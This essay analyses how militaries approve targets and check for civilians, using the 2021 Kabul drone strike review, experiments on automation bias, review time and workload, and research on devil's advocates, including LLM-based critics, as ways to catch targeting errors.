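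The car backed into the courtyard of his home at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit it at 4:53. Coren, Hollingsworth and Sidhu (2021) reported in *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle* that operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes. On either account, staff had studied the car all day but the place where they would strike it for only a few minutes.

The strike cell, a team in Qatar that ran the attack, did consider civilians. It reported two adult men at the scene and believed nobody else was there. According to McKenzie, it fired while the car was stationary to reduce the danger to bystanders, and set the missile to explode inside the vehicle.

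But the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike, told reporters that one child was visible on video about two minutes before launch. No operator noticed the child, and Stars and Stripes (2021) quoted Said as saying that the child was "100% not obvious". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that he also said two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch.

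The military later released some of the footage, which *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) describes as blurry and hard to interpret. The cameras filmed from above, which made people's height difficult to judge. The camera with the better angle into the courtyard had the lower resolution. Relatives said that some of the children had rushed out to greet Ahmadi and that one had got into the car. His arrival had drawn civilians towards the target, which a model that assumes people come and go at random would not predict.

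The CIA warned that children might be present, but only after the missile had been launched, Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*. Savage and colleagues infer from a shudder in the video that the missile may have flown for about 21 seconds. Even if the warning had reached the crew at once, they would have had very little time to divert the missile, and children were walking in the street just outside the courtyard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the teams supporting the strike cell could send it more context only through a secure chat.

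### What the Kabul review found

The Air Force Inspector General's published summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), is based on interviews with 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. It attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs.

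Central Command's earlier investigation shows how this worked. Khan obtained 66 pages of it through a lawsuit and reported on them in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (2023). Analysts took a package for explosives because someone handled it carefully, and took the car's "erratic route" for an attempt to avoid cameras. One official thought the people at the house were probably part of the plot, largely because someone shut the gate behind the car and someone (possibly one of the children) was running in the courtyard.

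The main danger of leaving the last check for civilians to people who have followed a suspect all day is that they have already decided what kind of person would be near the target. In WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, Khan describes similar errors in military files, including a case where a "heavy object" being dragged into a building turned out to be a child. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts a case in Afghanistan in which a drone pilot saw no weapons on a group of men and reasoned that they were hiding them under their clothes.

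For strikes made under time pressure in cities, the inspector general's summary recommends that commands adopt procedures against confirmation bias, share more of the overall picture during a mission, and review how they check for civilians before firing. The full report is classified. In a text published by Amnesty International USA, campaigners complained that civil society groups and the military's own studies had made the same recommendations many times without result.

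Said defended the operators by arguing that only someone who was really looking for a child would have noticed this one. That may be a fair reason not to punish them, but it is also a strong criticism of the procedure. A former official writing in Just Security asks why, after two decades of such strikes, nobody trained to spot children was there to look for them.

A better procedure would give that job to a second analyst who had not followed the car. Before launch, this analyst would have to report how many people were in view and whether any might be a child. Everyone watching, including other agencies, would share a voice line, and any report of a possible child would stop the launch until the commander had responded. This would require one more analyst and perhaps a minute. In Kabul, someone would at least have been looking for civilians, though the procedure might still have failed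 because the footage was so poor.

More time might also have helped. McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", but he also said there had been no time to study the daily routine around the target. A contract drone pilot told the magazine Coffee or Die that eight hours is a short time and that crews watch some targets for weeks or months. According to Khan, one witness said new intelligence indicated that the attack would not come until the next day, but staff feared losing the car. It was three kilometres from the airport, so their fear had some basis. The day before the strike, another American crew in Jalalabad reportedly waited for a suspect's wife and children to leave before firing. That report is second-hand and comes from Scott Ritter, a former weapons inspector quoted in Geographical Imaginations (2023).

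### Roofs, clouds and long flights

Some of the Kabul victims were in rooms beside the courtyard, where no overhead camera could have shown them. Seeing no civilians is therefore weaker evidence of their absence when people are likely to be indoors. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that civilians are at a house. If they would be outdoors and the crew would miss them one time in five, seeing nobody lowers that chance to 17 percent. If they would probably be indoors and the crew would miss them four times in five, it lowers the chance only to 44 percent. In the second case, the crew should report that they could not tell whether civilians were present, because "no civilians seen" would sound like a reason to fire.

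Often no aircraft is available for this check, or the picture is poor because of cloud or a weak data link. Watching 1,000 targets a day for half an hour each would also require about 21 drones overhead around the clock, not counting their flights to and from the area or any second drone to look for passers-by. A force trying to strike at that pace will be tempted to skip the check for targets it considers safe to strike, and these may include some it has misidentified.

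The longer a missile flies, the more out of date the last check for civilians before launch will be when it hits. If a building's occupants change at random, once every two hours on average, there is a 39 percent chance that they will change during a cruise missile's one-hour flight. Some newer cruise missiles can take new instructions in flight, but someone must be watching the target to know when to send them.

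### Warnings, phone data and the choice of hour

A warning is meant to get civilians to leave the target. Warnings suit strikes on buildings better than strikes on people because, as Just Security points out, a person who learns of an attack may flee, take shelter or prepare a defence. The enemy may also use the time to remove rockets from a building, though the force may still want to destroy the building. Some people will not receive the warning and others cannot walk, so a warning makes a fresh check for civilians more useful but does not replace it.

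Phone data can help where no aircraft is available, and Israel has reportedly used it to estimate how many people remained in parts of Gaza. But phone counts are more reliable for a district than for a particular house, and small children rarely carry phones. A dead network can also make a crowded district appear empty. Phone data is therefore safer as a reason to hold fire than as a reason to strike. A cluster of phones in a supposedly abandoned building is reason to check it again, but an absence of phones is only weak evidence that the building is empty.

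Choosing the hour of the strike is usually the easiest substitute, and it works even for weapons that nobody can divert. It uses the daily routines that the staleness formula leaves out. Offices and schools usually empty at night, but homes fill up, so the best hour depends on the whole area that the blast can reach. The late hour at Hawija, for instance, did little to protect people living nearby. War also disrupts routines, so planners with a fixed target should watch it for several days and nights to find the quietest hour, then look again when that hour comes.

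## What experiments show about review time and workload

Experimenters can give many people the same decisions, include some bad advice, and vary the review time or the procedure. The decisions are artificial, and most participants have never seen a target folder, but the researchers can change one thing at a time. Nobody can rerun the Kabul strike with ten more minutes of watching to see whether someone would have noticed the child.

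### Random advice in a simulated drone war

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that resemble target approval. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right.

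When the robot disagreed, 135 students in a laboratory reversed 58 percent of their identifications, and 423 American adults online reversed 67 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72 percent before the advice to 54 percent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 percent. A humanoid robot was hardly more persuasive than a machine that answered in a text box, which is closer to what targeting staff see.

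Lack of time doesn't explain these results. Participants could study the final photograph for as long as they liked, and they committed to an answer before the robot gave its own. But the symbol was no longer visible, so they couldn't determine the answer by looking longer. An officer who has an hour to consider only a name and a score is in much the same position.

Participants also had some reason to defer to the robot. In the laboratory, those who deferred had been 49 percent confident in their first answer on average, against 66 percent for those who did not. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The robot had warned that it could make mistakes, but participants had no record of its errors from which to learn that its advice was worthless. A measured error rate, which an audit of the target list could supply, might have helped them more than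 extra time.

Participants were less willing to change their judgment when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies. This suggests that bad advice to strike may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend repeating the work with people who have relevant expertise.

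### Identifying aircraft in seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had a limit of ten seconds for some aircraft and seven for others, and the images hid some of the features. In most rounds, an algorithm or a human analyst then made a suggestion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

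Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Switching was about three percentage points more common in the harder rounds, but the researchers combined shorter time limits and more heavily obscured aircraft into one measure of difficulty, so the experiment can't show how much of that small increase came from having three fewer seconds. Some of the advice was right, so not every switch was a mistake.

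Skill seems to have mattered at least as much. People who got every practice round right later changed their answers on an algorithm's advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. People who knew a little about AI changed their answers more often than those who knew nothing about it, and those who knew the most did so least often. But participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, which had no time limit, and guessing would have produced 2.5. The results are therefore hard to apply to analysts who identify equipment for a living.

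### Cadets and serving personnel

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjustment for skill and background.

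Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and the public had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. The cadets rejected correct suggestions about as often as the public did, in 44 percent of trials compared with 45 percent. Kahn and colleagues note that such rejections can also kill civilians. They cite the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

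Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The matched public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is a reason to show reviewers a system's test results, provided the results come from conditions like those of the current operation.

The largest study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found no automation bias. It tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was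 widest when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will sign whatever a machine produces, although Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. It provides less evidence about whether they catch mistakes. A reviewer who rejected one nomination in five at random would seem suitably sceptical, but the approved list would contain the same share of wrong targets as the original. More detail also made participants as willing to act on the software's recommendations as on a human officer's, which is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it.

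*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, compared correct and incorrect machine advice. In 2024 the researchers showed 81 Australian trainee officers clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, carrying a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others. The trainees decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated AI software, but neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference.

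The trainees could see the stranger, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, together with the results from Holbrook and colleagues, it suggests that people resist bad advice better when they can see the evidence than when they must remember it.

Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, were wary of a machine's advice on moral questions. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," though the same person might trust a computer to identify a depot.

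Experiments on students and online participants cannot show how a trained crew behaves when hesitation might get their colleagues killed. The participants were not exhausted or grieving, and no commander was waiting for an answer. Even the Israeli personnel knew that nobody would die as a result of their answers. Most sessions also involved only a dozen or so decisions, while a targeting officer may see software prove right hundreds of times before it makes a serious mistake. Training could help her spot an implausible nomination sooner, but habit could also make her slower to question a plausible one. Error rates in a real headquarters may therefore be higher or lower than those in the laboratory.

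### Waiting and thinking

Reviewers can wait out a minimum review time without thinking about the target. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a delay alongside two other ways of making people consider a question for themselves. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time.

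In one experiment, participants chose ingredients with advice from an AI. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, give their own answer first, or click a button to see the advice. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent under the other three procedures combined. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 percent to 27 percent under those three procedures.

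The three procedures did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the wait worked worse than answering first, though the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to use the wait to form their own view of the meal, which stayed on the screen throughout. A lawyer who waits 30 seconds without opening the target folder has no information on which to base a view.

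When the advice was bad, people using any of the procedures still did worse than people with no AI, who found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time on the same questions. Across all questions, the procedures barely changed accuracy, at 57 percent against 56 percent for people who saw the advice immediately, presumably because participants also made less use of good advice. For target approval, it may still be worth losing some good advice to reduce reliance on bad advice, because wrongly approving a fixed target can kill a family, while wrongly rejecting one usually means more work on the folder.

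Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a force should be careful about judging a review screen by how much its officers like it.

A shorter pause can also help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to wait ten seconds between seeing the AI's advice and making a final decision, but only when they rated their trust in the AI above eight out of ten. The pause reduced over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate. A different group saw an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the advice when their trust was below five, and their decisions did not improve.

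A short delay can help people who are about to accept advice too easily. A targeting system could impose one when an officer has approved a long run of nominations without opening their evidence. The comparison isn't a fair test of whether a pause works only after the advice, because the message before the advice was meant to make distrustful people rely on the AI more, while the later pause was meant to make trusting people rely on it less.

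Time spent reading advice is a poor measure of care. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared ways of presenting a language model's advice. In a numerical task, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the question itself, when they had to work out the model's answer from its reasoning. But spending longer did not necessarily come with better judgement about when to rely on the model. An investigator who finds that an officer kept a file open for ten minutes would still need to find out what she checked.

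### Answering first when time is short

Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's recommendation seems to matter most when they are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), the order made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or over-reliance when people had plenty of time. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were quicker but over-relied on it more often. In one comparison, they took about 43 seconds to answer, compared with about 66 for people who answered before seeing the advice. Accuracy was similar either way, so a commander who required this step under time pressure would get slower reviews and more independent judgement, but not necessarily fewer errors overall.

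The participants in the simulated drone war also answered before the robot did, and most changed their answers when it disagreed. Recording an initial answer offers little protection if that answer is a guess. A reviewer needs enough evidence to form a view and enough time to look again if the software contradicts it.

Pathology experiments show in more detail how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports 38 cases in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement and 29 in which the advice corrected a mistake. When bad advice misled participants, their estimates were off by an average of 19 points without time pressure and 28 points with it, though the difference is only suggestive with so few cases. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that participants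 gave AI advice more weight under time pressure, 0.55 compared with 0.49 without it, on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice completely.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports that time pressure did not make harmful deference more frequent, though it notes that the way the experiment simulated time pressure may be one reason. The size of an error has no obvious equivalent when an officer either approves or rejects a target. But it could matter for estimates of civilian harm, where Dorsey fears that commanders will anchor on the software's figure.

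### Long shifts and rare mistakes

None of these experiments tested whether people make better decisions when they have fewer cases. The argument for a workload cap rests on older research into attention. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth described experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. After the first half hour, they missed more of the jumps. Later experiments have found similar declines in detection in many monitoring tasks, though reviewing a varied set of target folders is less monotonous than watching a dial.

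People also miss things more often when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had participants look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. In target approval, the rare item is the mistaken nomination, and reviewers are used to approving.

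Some misses of rare targets are slips that people notice straight away. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that letting participants correct their previous answer removed most of the increase in misses that occurs when targets are rare, at least in a simple search task. A targeting system could delay acting on each approval for a few minutes so that the officer can withdraw it. This would help if she clicked too hastily, but not if she believed a false report.

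More accurate software can make reviewers less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80, leaving 20. If better software makes only ten mistakes and reviewers catch half of them, five remain. The list is safer, although reviewers now remove only five errors instead of 80.

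A cap on daily reviews can reduce fatigue and haste, but mistakes will still be rare among the nominations an officer sees. If 1 percent of nominations are wrong, an officer who reviews 50 a day will see a mistake about once every two days, and one who reviews 20 a day will see one about every five days. Planted errors would give officers more practice at finding mistakes. Because the two measures address different causes of missed mistakes, a force would probably need both.

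### The legal limit on cervical smears

American law already caps the workload in one kind of tedious, high-stakes review, the screening of slides for cervical cancer. In 1987 newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff had missed signs of the disease, and Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The resulting regulations forbid anyone to screen more than 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, even across several laboratories. Screening 100 must take at least eight hours, and part-time staff have proportionally lower limits.

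The regulations set an absolute maximum of 100 and forbid laboratories to use it as a performance target. A supervisor must set each examiner's own limit based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. Under a similar rule for target approval, a headquarters could not treat the cap as a daily quota, and it could give a new officer fewer nominations than an experienced one.

It is hard to tell whether the cap itself has prevented missed cancers, because the same reforms required laboratories to re-examine at least 10 percent of the slides that screeners had passed as negative, and screening methods later changed. There appears to be no comparison of error rates that isolates the cap's effect.

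Better evidence comes from machine-assisted screening. Some systems pick out the areas of a slide most likely to be abnormal. Under guidance from 2010, a slide counts as half if the examiner looks only at those areas, so one person could review 200 slides in a day. But Elsheikh and colleagues reported in the journal *Cancer Cytopathology* that year that examiners using one such system were significantly less accurate when they reviewed more than 100 slides a day. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using such systems average no more than 70 slides a day per examiner.

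If a force adopted a cap and then bought software that summarised each target folder, commanders would have a similar argument for raising the cap. They should first measure whether reviewers still catch as many errors at the higher rate.

The number itself should not carry over from slides to targets, because an examiner has the whole specimen under the microscope, while an officer may have to call another agency and wait to learn whether two reports came from the same informant.

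### Five seconds and longer minimums

ARI's proposed five-second minimum for autonomous weapons is shorter than the seven seconds Horowitz and Kahn gave participants in an experiment designed to put them under pressure. Those participants only had to compare a few visible features. Five seconds might prevent an accidental click, but these experiments give no reason to think it is long enough to check a nomination against its evidence.

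Pauses of ten and 30 seconds reduced over-reliance in civilian tasks where participants could consider the question during the wait. This supports adding a short delay to a review screen while the officer can see the evidence. It does not show that 30 seconds is enough for a target folder, and none of these studies tested a minimum of several minutes. The officer would also need a specific task during the delay, such as recording what she thinks the building is and how old the newest image is before the software's score appears.

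A force could find a suitable minimum review time by experiment. It could take old folders for which it now knows the correct answers, add realistic errors to some of them, and randomly assign serving reviewers to minimums of one, five or 15 minutes. Some reviewers would handle 20 folders in a shift and others 60. The researchers would count the errors each group caught and the valid targets it rejected, and compare results from the start and end of the shift. They should also include a group with no time limit and access to other sources, to show how many errors reviewers cannot find by spending more time with the folder alone.

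## What experiments and institutions show about dissent

Some mistakes that an officer could not find in a target folder are obvious to someone else on the staff. In the warehouse example, a junior analyst may have read a report, filed elsewhere, that displaced families are sleeping in the building. Whether she can stop the strike depends on how she can object and who has to respond.

### Four routes for an objection

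Someone concerned about families a strike might harm could take that concern to a devil's advocate, a person the group has assigned to argue against its plan. The advocate can raise the concern at the next targeting meeting, but nobody has to answer it. The strike stays on schedule unless the commander reconsiders, and a record exists only if someone takes minutes.

A protected right to object would let a reviewer voice her own doubts about a target. The US State Department has given its employees such a right for policy disagreements since 1971. They can send a written message through its Dissent Channel, the policy planning staff must reply, and managers may not punish the sender. This leaves a good record, but a reply normally takes 30 to 60 working days, and the policy continues in the meantime. A version for targeting would need an officer on duty to answer objections, and the strike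 would have to wait for the answer.

A veto holder can halt a strike without persuading anyone, although a higher authority may overrule the veto, as a government can overrule its red card holder. The rules of the operation determine whether the holder must record any reasons. Few forces would give a junior analyst a veto, so she would still have to convince the person who has one.

An outside review office, such as an inspector general or an intelligence unit with its own chief, can call for files and put its findings in writing. It usually can't control the timing of a strike, and the commanders who receive its findings may not be required to reply. Its main advantage is that its staff don't depend for promotion on the officers they criticise.

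In practice these forms overlap. American legal advisers can only recommend, but a commander who always follows their advice in effect gives them a veto. According to press reports at the time, General Tommy Franks held fire in October 2001 because his legal adviser objected to striking a building in Afghanistan where American officers believed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar was hiding. Omar escaped. Such cases rarely become public, because reporters and investigators have little to look into when a strike never happens. Most known objections are therefore ones that failed, which probably makes dissent look less useful than it is.

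### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Most experiments on dissent have tested the devil's advocate, who is easy to add to a meeting. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since 1969 of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, a rival method in which the critic also has to propose an alternative. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies of organisations support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and the field studies practising managers, which may explain some of the difference. The experiments also left out leadership, a serious gap for target approval, where the critic has to persuade a commander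 who outranks everyone else in the room.

Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found in an experiment with 25 groups, reported in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, that groups using a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce the plans.

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one "member" argued for a high sum, with identical arguments whether that member seemed sincere or had been asked by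 the experimenter to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether the advocate's real opinion mattered. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who followed a fixed script. In three versions, the experimenter asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group knew that she believed what she was arguing, knew that she believed the opposite, or didn't know her view. None of these versions led participants to propose more or better solutions. They did so only when she was a sincere dissenter whom nobody had asked to object, even though the advocate in one version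 had the same opinion and used the same words.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. The researchers also measured different things. Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, whereas an officer approving a target mainly needs to learn one fact, such as that families live there. An assigned critic who finds that fact is useful even if he does little to stimulate anyone's thinking. But the first experiment suggests that if he finds nothing specific, a commander who has listened to his ritual objection may approve the strike with more confidence than before.

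A military force can't order people to disagree sincerely, but it can make objecting safe for those who do and tell assigned critics to look for evidence instead of arguing against everything. A red team that picks the nominations it doubts is closer to sincere dissent than one that must oppose the whole list, though Nemeth's second experiment leaves some doubt about whether any appointed critic can provide the full benefit of sincere dissent.

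Even a technique that works in experiments may go unused. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on 12 structured techniques for intelligence analysis and found moderate to strong evidence for three, including devil's advocacy. He also surveyed 80 analysts at an American intelligence agency. One in three said they never used such techniques, although a 2004 law requires them. Use of the techniques was related to training but had no statistically significant relationship with time pressure. This suggests that training matters, though a survey of 80 analysts could have missed a modest effect of time pressure. RAND found that American intelligence agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques improved their work.

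The US Army's training of critics has been unstable. Its red-team school opened at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004 and closed in 2021. The Army revived it in 2023, then left it without paid instructors. An organisation that controls its critics' budget may cut it without having decided that they were wrong.

### A language model as the critic

Software could play devil's advocate without the career risk a person might face. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an LLM in this role with 350 people in 120 groups. Each group judged whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first answered alone, then saw an AI model's prediction and discussed the case by text. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on biased data, leaving out Black defendants with few previous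 offences. In testing, the model was right 66 percent of the time overall but 48 percent of the time for such defendants.

Some groups had no critic. In the others, a language model challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view, either with a few questions at the start or throughout the discussion. Only the critic that challenged the AI's prediction throughout significantly improved accuracy. The gain was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and the evidence for it is weak because the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047) and four versions were tested.

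No version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong predictions, which is the more important result for target approval. The improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendant in the model's training data, and not reliably on other kinds. If the same happened with target-nominating software, the critic would help least in a new theatre of war. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the critic might do better with information about the model's training data. A targeting staff could supply that, along with the dates and origins of the evidence.

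Participants sometimes ignored a critic that repeated itself. One wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." The groups with the most successful critic rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a critic did. Staff opinion is therefore as poor a guide to how well a critic works as it is to how well review screens work.

A later experiment found a much larger benefit when a language model gave broader help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts the others lacked, and each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so a group had to pool its information to find the right one. A language model that had not been given the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members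 and played devil's advocate when agreement came too fast. With its help, 56.5 percent of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6 percent without it.

The experiment tested the devil's advocate together with the summaries and prompts, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Groups in which everyone saw the model's messages also revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average against 1.7, so part of the benefit probably came from getting people to say what they knew. The analyst who has read about the families has private information of this kind. Her colleagues need someone to ask her whether she knows anything that isn't in the folder more than they need a fierce argument about the warehouse. A human chair could ask this too, but the experiment compared the software only with having no facilitator.

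### Israel's devil's advocate office

The best-known permanent office for challenging assessments in any intelligence service dates from Israel's failure to foresee the Arab attack of October 1973. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, military intelligence set up a control department in 1974, on the recommendation of a commission of inquiry, to check and contradict the assessments of other branches. It is often called Ifha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turned out to be true". The office reviews broad judgements about an enemy's intentions, not individual targets, so its history is only an analogy for target approval.

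In the three weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the head of the office warned four times that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were written and went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. The prevailing assessment did not change. Leaks about a failure of this size may be selective, because several institutions had blame to shift, but if the report is right, the office objected as its founders had wanted.

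The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* concludes that Israeli intelligence still had no effective process for questioning assumptions. Senior officials treated their view of Hamas as beyond question, and analysts who thought the group had changed could not persuade them. Although the office could send its warnings to anyone, it could not make recipients act on them.

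Junior staff had no more success with their warnings. A paper from IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email in which a sergeant in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, warned senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack that Hamas's invasion plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare describes a noncommissioned officer, perhaps the same one, who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians. Superiors also largely ignored reports of suspicious activity from soldiers who watched the Gaza border.

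Israel had some warning of the October 7 attack, contrary to early assessments, as Wyss (2024) points out in *The October 7 Attack*. The Israeli military published findings from its own review in February 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025). Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that military investigators found at least five warning signs had arrived the night before the attack, one involving dozens of mobile phone SIM cards, and that officers explained them away. Dozens of intelligence reservists, some of them lieutenant colonels, later told the State Comptroller that the military was still stifling dissent. Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* gives only their side, but serving officers had little to gain by complaining.

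There is no public count of how often the office had raised false alarms, so nobody can say how unreasonable it was to discount these warnings. The case therefore does not show that standing critics are useless.

### Why a standing critic loses its audience

Suppose again that 100 of the 1,000 nominations on a target list are wrong. If a critic objects to all 1,000, its objections give the commander no information, because the chance that any one nomination is wrong is still 10 percent. If it objects to 90 of the wrong nominations and 180 of the 900 right ones, an objection raises the chance of a mistake to one in three. A commander would be foolish to ignore that, even though two in three of the critic's objections are mistaken.

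Commanders are therefore likely to stop listening to a critic whose job is to contradict everything, partly because of how that job is defined. The remedy is to let the critic choose its objections and to record how many prove correct. Commanders would then have either a reason to listen or evidence that the critic needed replacing.

They should also have to answer in writing, as they would to lift a red team's hold. The answer should have to address the evidence in the objection, since the lieutenant colonel's reply shows that a duty merely to respond would achieve little. For the warehouse, the commander would have to say what evidence shows that the families have left, or why he accepts the risk to them. The answer should go back to the person who objected, who may know that it is wrong. It also has to be kept where the next reviewer will look, which reportedly did not happen with the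 analyst's note on the school in Minab.

### Rank and the anonymous flag

One experiment found that anonymity, which seems an obvious way to protect a junior analyst, can backfire. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people in Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus. The researchers gave the two ranks different instructions so that they would disagree about whom to promote or which contractor to hire.

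Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a language model raised its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this.

Juniors who could use the relay typed somewhat more but felt less psychologically safe. They rated their safety at 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 without AI and 4.08 when the model made only its own arguments. They were also less satisfied with the outcome. Some had watched the seniors dismiss their views. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Others disliked waiting for the model, which posted only once every eight messages.

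Only about a dozen juniors used each version, so the numbers are rough. The groups also chose between a cautious and a bold option, with no right answer, so the study can't show whether the seniors were wrong to ignore the relayed views. The study tested a disguised objection, and an anonymous flag might carry more weight if everyone knew it came from a qualified colleague, but no experiment here has tested that.

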